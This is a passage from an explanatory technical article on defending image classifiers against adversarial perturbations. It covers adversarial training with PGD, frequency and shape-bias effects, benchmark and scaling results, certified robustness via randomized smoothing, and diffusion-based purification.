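min over θ of E[ max *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ],

where E is the average over the training pictures. The inner maximisation is an attack and the outer minimisation is training. The two alternate in a loop:

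1. Take a small batch of training pictures with their correct labels.
2. Run several steps of PGD on each picture against the network's current weights, starting from a random point within the budget.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed pictures, still with the correct labels, and the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights.
4. Shift the weights slightly to reduce the loss, then repeat with another batch and new perturbations.

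The perturbations must be recomputed each time because the network's weak points change with its weights. Step 3 treats each perturbation as fixed, although the perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut for smooth functions and exact maxima. A ReLU network attacked with PGD meets neither condition, but the loss under attack still fell steadily during training.

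Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against seven-step PGD attacks with an L-infinity limit of 8 grey levels. The network was 87.3% accurate on unperturbed pictures and 45.8% accurate under a 20-step PGD attack. The same design reached 95.2% on unperturbed pictures when trained only on ordinary ones. Network size also mattered. Some small digit classifiers could learn from ordinary pictures but gave every picture the same label when trained against PGD.

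PGD perturbations computed to fool an ordinary network lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy only from 87.3% to 86.0%, while those computed to fool a second adversarially trained network lowered it to 64.2%. The trained network's remaining weaknesses are therefore mostly different from those of an ordinary network.

When Yin and colleagues ran PGD on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the energy of the perturbations was spread fairly evenly over all frequencies. For an adversarially trained network, it was concentrated at low frequencies, as it is in photographs.

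The training objective has no frequency term, but the lower contrast of photographs at high frequencies can explain this shift. In the earlier example of a cat, reversing the wave of 100 cycles per image took a change of 2 grey levels, and reversing the wave of 4 cycles took 50. An attacker with a budget of 8 grey levels can therefore reverse the fine wave but not the coarse one. A network that relies on the fine wave has a high loss in step 3, so training lowers its gain at that frequency.

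### Better with noise, worse with fog

Yin and colleagues mapped this change in sensitivity with their single-wave test. Each point on a map is the error rate for one frequency and direction.

The adversarially trained network made far fewer errors than the ordinary one at high frequencies but slightly more at the very lowest. With random noise confined to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the adversarially trained one.

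Among common kinds of image damage, random noise has much more of its energy at high frequencies than photographs do, while fog and reduced contrast mostly change low frequencies. The table shows accuracy on damaged CIFAR-10 pictures, averaged over five levels of severity. One network was trained on pictures with added Gaussian noise, and another had a low-pass filter in front of it.

| Damage | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Trained with noise | Low-pass filter |
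|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 87.3% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | 92.3% | 74.5% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 82.1% | 79.1% | 89.3% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 71.9% | 81.9% |
| Reduced contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 57.0% | 69.2% |

All three altered networks did better than the ordinary one on noise and blur, and worse on fog and reduced contrast. A plain low-pass filter produced the same pattern, so a shift towards low frequencies is a good explanation.

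Adversarial training lowered the network's accuracy by 9 points on undamaged pictures, 17 points on pictures with fog and 5 points on pictures with altered contrast, so only fog revealed an extra weakness. However, an earlier study that Yin and colleagues cite found that adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% at the most severe contrast setting.

The frequency explanation also has limits. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average spectrum as fog. The network became less sensitive to low-frequency waves, as expected, but its accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Fog and noise can match in strength at every frequency and still look very different, because the waves in fog combine into smooth, connected patches.

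### Shape bias as a result of robustness

Adversarial training also changes how networks respond to cue-conflict images. In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) compared three ordinary ImageNet networks with adversarially trained versions of the same architectures. Both the adversarial training and the attacks used seven steps of PGD and an L2 budget of 3, which would change each pixel value by about two grey levels if spread evenly.

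Each cell in the table gives the figure for the ordinary network, then the adversarially trained one. Filter roughness is the average total variation of the convolutional filters, based on the differences between neighbouring weights.

| Network | Shape choices | Unperturbed | Under PGD | Filter roughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 26.39%, 65.32% | 56.52%, 39.83% | 0.18%, 22.27% | 110.20, 63.59 |
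| GoogLeNet | 25.08%, 65.56% | 69.78%, 43.57% | 0.08%, 31.23% | 36.53, 22.79 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.20%, 70.36% | 76.13%, 57.90% | 0.35%, 36.11% | 18.35, 19.96 |

On average, shape choices rose from about 25% to 67%. Training used no repainted pictures, edge maps or anything else designed to promote the use of shape, so the higher shape bias was a by-product of training against perturbations.

Adversarial training made the first-layer filters visibly smoother in all three designs. To check whether this blocks fine noise, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen passed clean and noisy pictures through the ordinary and adversarially trained versions of AlexNet. Noise made the first layer's activation maps rougher in the ordinary version but left them about as smooth in the adversarially trained one.

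But average roughness rose slightly in ResNet-50, the most robust of the three networks after training, so a network can become robust without its filters getting smoother on average. This agrees with the earlier finding that smoothing a finished network's filters gave it little protection.

Other tests support the idea that adversarially trained networks depend more on shape. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen used only pictures that both the ordinary and adversarially trained versions of a network had originally classified correctly. When they cut these pictures into patches and shuffled them, the ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 58.0% and the adversarially trained one 34.5%. On silhouettes, the ordinary network recognised 4.0% and the adversarially trained one 22.3%. They describe the adversarially trained networks' advantage on pictures without texture as consistent, but the adversarially trained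 GoogLeNet did slightly worse than the ordinary one on repainted pictures (12.5% compared with 13.7%).

Greater reliance on shape did not make the networks more robust to image damage in general. On the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C, adversarial training raised AlexNet's accuracy from 35.1% to 44.9%, but lowered GoogLeNet's from 58.3% to 38.8% and ResNet-50's from 56.9% to 48.8%.

Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen compared the image regions that activated each channel in the networks with regions that people had labelled, such as "dog" or "striped". In GoogLeNet, adversarial training doubled the number of channels that best matched a colour, raised the number that matched a texture by 34%, and reduced the number that matched whole objects by 20%. Switching off individual channels showed that the "texture" channels also helped the networks recognise shapes, so a network can become more shape-biased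 while containing more texture detectors.

The ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained on repainted pictures had changed in the same way, with more colour and texture channels and fewer object channels. Yet training on repainted pictures gave the lowest accuracy under attack among Gavrikov and Keuper's 48 networks. So although adversarial training can produce a shape bias, that bias may not be what makes the network robust.

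Robust networks rely on a wider range of frequencies than people do, and they can also differ from people in which images they classify as cats or dogs. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that ImageNet models trained against perturbations of 4/255 can still place category boundaries differently from people.

### The best results and the effect of scale

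*RobustBench* is a public ranking of robust image classifiers. It tests them with AutoAttack and invites adaptive attacks, particularly where AutoAttack may have overestimated a model's robustness. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined the 186 adversarially trained models in the ranking, the newest of which date from 2024. The table shows the model in each category with the highest accuracy under AutoAttack.

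| Pictures and budget | Under AutoAttack | Unperturbed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% |

All four use MeanSparse, a method that suppresses small deviations of features from their average in an adversarially trained network. However, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a different network as first on CIFAR-10, with an accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack. Adaptive attacks may explain the difference, because they can lower a model's score and so change its rank.

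*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports the highest ImageNet figure, from a model outside Bunzel's table. The model, a transformer with a billion parameters trained on about a billion captioned web images, reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, 11.4 points above the previous record. It was trained only against L-infinity perturbations, but it also beat earlier models trained that way by about 14 points under L2 attacks.

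Training on this scale was feasible because most of it used small pictures of 112 by 112 pixels and a single attack step. A short second stage used full-size pictures and three attack steps. In a test with a smaller transformer, using small pictures in the first stage cut computation by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy by only 2 points.

Making a network larger does not by itself make it robust. *Dithering Defense* (2026) attacked three undefended versions of DINOv2, with 21 million to 300 million parameters, on an image-retrieval task. Every attack reduced the retrieval score to below 1.6% for all three. Size seems to help more against perturbations that aren't computed from the network's gradient. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that the success rate of attacks using masks and common corruptions falls with the logarithm of model size.

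With adversarial training, scale does help, but progress is slow. The 73.71% network comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, who trained it on 500 million mostly synthetic pictures. They also trained many smaller networks and fitted their loss with a formula. For training pictures of perfect quality, it is

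loss = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but *E* stays. The fitted formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off at about 90%. Getting there would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024.

Bartoldson and colleagues then asked whether people could do better on the same perturbed pictures. Three team members classified the 2,629 pictures that had fooled their best network. Assuming people would classify the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted limit.

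They judged 727 of the 2,629 pictures invalid because the original object was no longer recognisable. In 39% of these, the perturbation had created a clear picture of something else, which misled most of the people as well as the network. Removing the invalid pictures raised the network's robust accuracy to 79.5% and the estimated accuracy for people to 96.5%.

Three researchers from the team make a small and unusual sample, and CIFAR-10 pictures are so small that some are hard to recognise even when unperturbed. The participants' accuracy on the clean versions was also well below perfect, though about 25 percentage points higher than on the perturbed ones. Still, the invalid pictures show that some perturbations fool this network by changing what people see, whereas a pattern that people ignore is enough to fool an ordinary network. Part of the remaining error therefore comes from the perturbation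 budget itself, which is large enough to make a small picture of a horse look like something else.

### Voting on noisy copies

Adversarial training can't rule out a perturbation that the attack used in training failed to find. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave a method that can, which builds a smoothed classifier *g* from any base classifier *f*. Given a picture *x*, *g* returns the class that *f* chooses most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel value.

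Let *p*₁ be the probability that *f* gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and *p*₂ the probability of the second most common answer. Then no perturbation with an L2 norm smaller than

*R* = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

can change the answer of *g*. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. The certified radius *R* grows with the amount of noise and with the lead of the winning class.

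Suppose σ is 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and 90% of the noisy copies of a cat picture are classified as "cat" and 10% as "dog". The radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. In a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, that covers every perturbation that changes each value by up to 0.42 grey levels, as well as a change of 163 grey levels to a single value.

The proof considers the worst base classifier that would give these percentages. With two classes, this is one with a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation. Moving the picture a distance *d* towards such a boundary lowers the share of correct votes from *p*₁ to

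Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − *d*/σ).

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.5 lowers the share from 90% to 61%, so "cat" is still the majority label. At a length of 0.64, the share falls to 50%. Any other base classifier with the same percentages does at least as well. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the formula gives the largest radius that *p*₁, *p*₂ and σ alone can justify.

The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. With σ = 0.5, a typical noise pattern has an L2 length of about 194, roughly 300 times the certified radius. This fits the linear argument, in which random changes mostly cancel. It also helps explain why noise training failed for Goodfellow and colleagues, who limited the noise to the same size per pixel as the attack.

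Voting alone doesn't make a network robust. For example, if the base classifier *f* is linear and has two classes, the smoothed classifier *g* gives the same answers as *f*. The base classifier also has to recognise very noisy pictures, and learning to do so changes which frequencies it can use.

Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies. At σ = 0.5, it adds a random wave with an amplitude of about 1 grey level at every frequency of a picture 224 pixels wide. Suppose a cat's body produces a wave of 4 cycles per image with an amplitude of 5 grey levels, and its fur a wave of 100 cycles with an amplitude of 0.2. The body's wave is still clear, but the fur's is lost in the noise. A network could still recover some of the evidence from the fur by combining many fine waves.

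In the earlier formula for two patterns, the best weight for each pattern is its average strength divided by its variance. Noise with a standard deviation of 5 grey levels in each pattern lowers the broad pattern's weight from 0.1 to 0.08 and the faint pattern's from 2 to 0.02. The network still uses the faint pattern, but an attacker gains much less by reversing it.

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reported these results on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that *g* classifies correctly with a radius at least as large as the one shown.

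| L2 radius | Unperturbed accuracy | Certified accuracy | Noise (σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

Changing every pixel value by one grey level produces a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 1.5, so the third row of the table covers it. The usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 per value allows a norm of up to 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table.

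These figures are historical and come from base classifiers trained on noisy pictures. A later method, denoised smoothing, removes the noise from the picture before passing it to an existing classifier, which avoids training a new one from scratch. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024), which adapts existing classifiers to the noise, still described randomised smoothing as the leading way to certify robustness to L2 perturbations.

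The guarantee also depends on how many noisy copies the network classifies, because *p*₁ has to be estimated. Suppose *f* gives the same answer for every copy, σ is 0.5 and the acceptable risk of a false certificate is 0.1%. With 100 copies, we can conclude only that *p*₁ is at least 93.3%, which gives a radius of 0.75. With 10,000 copies the radius is 1.6, and with 100,000 it is 1.9. A thousand times the computation therefore makes the radius about 2.5 times as large.

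### Rebuilding the picture

A diffusion model is a generative model that learns to turn noise into realistic pictures by removing a little noise at a time. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) used one as a defence called DiffPure. DiffPure first mixes the attacked picture with random noise *z*:

*x*ₜ = √*a* · *x* + √(1 − *a*) · *z*,

where *a* falls from 1 towards 0 as the diffusion time *t* increases. The model then removes the noise step by step, and an ordinary classifier receives the result.

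A rough calculation shows why this might work. An L-infinity perturbation of 4 grey levels, with its energy spread evenly over the spectrum, has an amplitude of about 0.04 at each frequency. Noise of 16 grey levels per pixel has an amplitude of about 0.14, which is stronger than the perturbation but weaker than both the fur wave of 0.2 and the body wave of 5 in the last example. The diffusion model can therefore recover much of the cat, while the perturbation is lost among similar random patterns in the noise. The model replaces any lost fine detail with plausible fur.

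*Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023) explains that adding more noise, through a longer diffusion time, removes the perturbation more reliably but may leave the rebuilt picture unlike the original. With enough noise, the model could turn an unclear picture of a cat into a clear picture of a dog. Shortening the diffusion time reduces this risk but may leave part of the perturbation in place. Some versions therefore use the attacked picture to guide the removal of noise. *NADD* (2026) instead amplifies the noise.

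Versions of the purifier from 2025 keep the low frequencies of the attacked picture and rebuild mainly the higher ones. This makes sense against ordinary attacks on CNNs, since most of the damage comes from the middle and high frequencies and the coarse content identifies the object. But the purifier also keeps any perturbation in the low frequencies, and Zhang and colleagues' attacks did serious damage even in the lowest band. An adaptive attack on such a purifier should therefore put much of its perturbation budget into the low frequencies.

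### Stronger attacks on purification

Purification is difficult to test because the attacker needs a gradient through the whole process. Each denoising step multiplies the gradient by some factor. Over a hundred steps, a factor of 0.9 shrinks the gradient to less than a thirty-thousandth of its size, and a factor of 1.1 enlarges it almost 14,000 times. Storing the calculations for every step takes a lot of memory, and the random noise makes the gradient differ from one run to the next.

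"Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification" introduced DiffPure and computed the gradients needed to attack it with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards instead of storing every step. In tests on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and pictures of faces, using AutoAttack and an attack that averages gradients over random draws, DiffPure did much better than earlier defences.

*DiffAttack* (2023) showed that those attacks had been too weak, so the first reported accuracies were too high. It attributed the attacks' failure to vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness, and introduced an attack that handled all three and succeeded against diffusion-based purifiers. As with the simpler cleaning methods, how far a purifier's robust accuracy can be trusted depends on the strength of the best attack tried on the entire system.

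According to the original paper, DiffPure also can't defend against changes in an image's colours, because diffusion models are sensitive to colour. Such changes can be large and smooth, which puts them at low frequencies, where added noise hides very little.

### Cost, guarantee and ordinary accuracy

The three defences put their costs in different places.

| Defence | Extra training | Extra work per picture | Guarantee |
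|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Many times the usual amount | None | None |
| Randomised smoothing | Training on noise, or a denoiser | Many noisy copies | L2 radius, with a small chance of error |
| Diffusion purification | A diffusion model, but no new classifier | Many denoising steps | None |

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. The finished network runs as fast as any other of its size. *Purify++* (2023) describes the main advantage of purification as the ability to put a purifier in front of an existing classifier without retraining the classifier. But purification takes longer as the diffusion time increases, and the original DiffPure was too slow for real-time use. Smoothing is also slow when it produces certificates, though its noisy copies can be processed in parallel,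 whereas denoising steps must run one after another.

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones and found that the robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of these comparisons used an ordinary model of a similar design, because no one had published the ordinary accuracy of the exact design. The most robust ImageNet model in Bunzel's table is 12.2 points less accurate than the best ordinary one, which is 91.0% accurate. With smoothing, the accuracy loss grows with the noise, and with purification it depends on how much of the picture the diffusion model has to rebuild.

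Two older results allow a rough comparison at the same ImageNet budget, an L2 norm of 3. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 of Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen was 57.9% accurate on unperturbed pictures and 36.1% accurate under seven steps of PGD. The smoothed classifier of Cohen and colleagues was 44% accurate on unperturbed pictures and had a certified accuracy of 12%. The 36.1% is an upper limit on robust accuracy, since a stronger attack could lower it. The 12% is a lower limit, because some pictures without a certificate may still resist every attack within the budget.
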